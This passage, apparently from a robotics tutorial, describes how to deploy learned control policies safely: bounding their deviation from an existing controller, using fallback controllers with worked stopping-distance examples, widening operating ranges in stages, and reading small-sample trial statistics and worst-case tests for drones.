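6. Let the policy change the existing controller's command by at most a small amount a, and raise a in stages. If the existing controller is u = −0.618x in the one-coordinate example, the policy can push the position off by at most 1.62a, however badly it behaves. With a = 0.1, that is 0.16.
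7. Keep the simple controller running as a fallback, and switch to it when the machine leaves a region from which it can recover. For example, a drone flying at 1 metre per second that brakes by tilting 20 degrees needs 14 centimetres to stop. If it takes 0.1 seconds to switch and tilt, it travels another 10, so the fallback has to take over at least 24 centimetres from a wall.
8. Widen the operating range one condition at a time, then in combination, and return to step 1 with the new logs.

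In step 7, the fallback should start from the policy's last command, because a sudden jump in the command can disturb the machine. The EXL-50U controller suits this because its formula computes a change to the previous command. Xing and colleagues limited each test to a fixed window, after which the usual controller resumed.

Saj and colleagues followed the last step by raising the payload from 0 to 25 per cent of the drone's weight. In flights with a payload swinging from a thread, they cut the time for a figure-eight from 15 seconds to 3. The error grew from 5.5 to 14.1 centimetres, but the drone stayed stable. For a first flight in wind, *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* recommends hovering under motion capture, then flying in front of fans, and only then going outdoors.

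### What a few dozen runs reveal about the worst case

Small trials leave wide margins of error. The walking robot failed in 2 of 20 pulls, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Large differences between controllers are still informative. If two controllers were equally good, a gap as large as 18 successes against 11 would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The hand succeeded 10 times out of 10 at one clearance and 9 out of 10 at the next, a difference that could easily be chance.

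Repeated runs on one machine share the same hidden parameters. Flying a single drone 1,000 times averages out gusts and sensor noise, but it tests only one mass, one set of motors and one delay. The sample size for the worst case over models is therefore the number of different machines, and a random sample of ten drones will probably miss a fault that affects 5 per cent of drones.

A more efficient test is to reproduce on the machine the worst model found in simulation, by attaching a payload, delaying the sensor signal in software or scaling down the command to one motor. The designer can also measure the real gain margin by multiplying the commands by a factor that slowly moves away from 1, with the fallback ready. These tests check the simulator's prediction where it matters most, but they cannot find a failure that the designer has not thought of and the simulator does not model.

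A single run can show that an uncertainty set is wrong. If the real machine does worse than the worst simulated model in the same test, by more than noise can explain, the set does not contain the machine. This is probably what happened with the domain-randomized drone that oscillated with no payload, and the set most likely left out something about the sensors, the motors or the delay.
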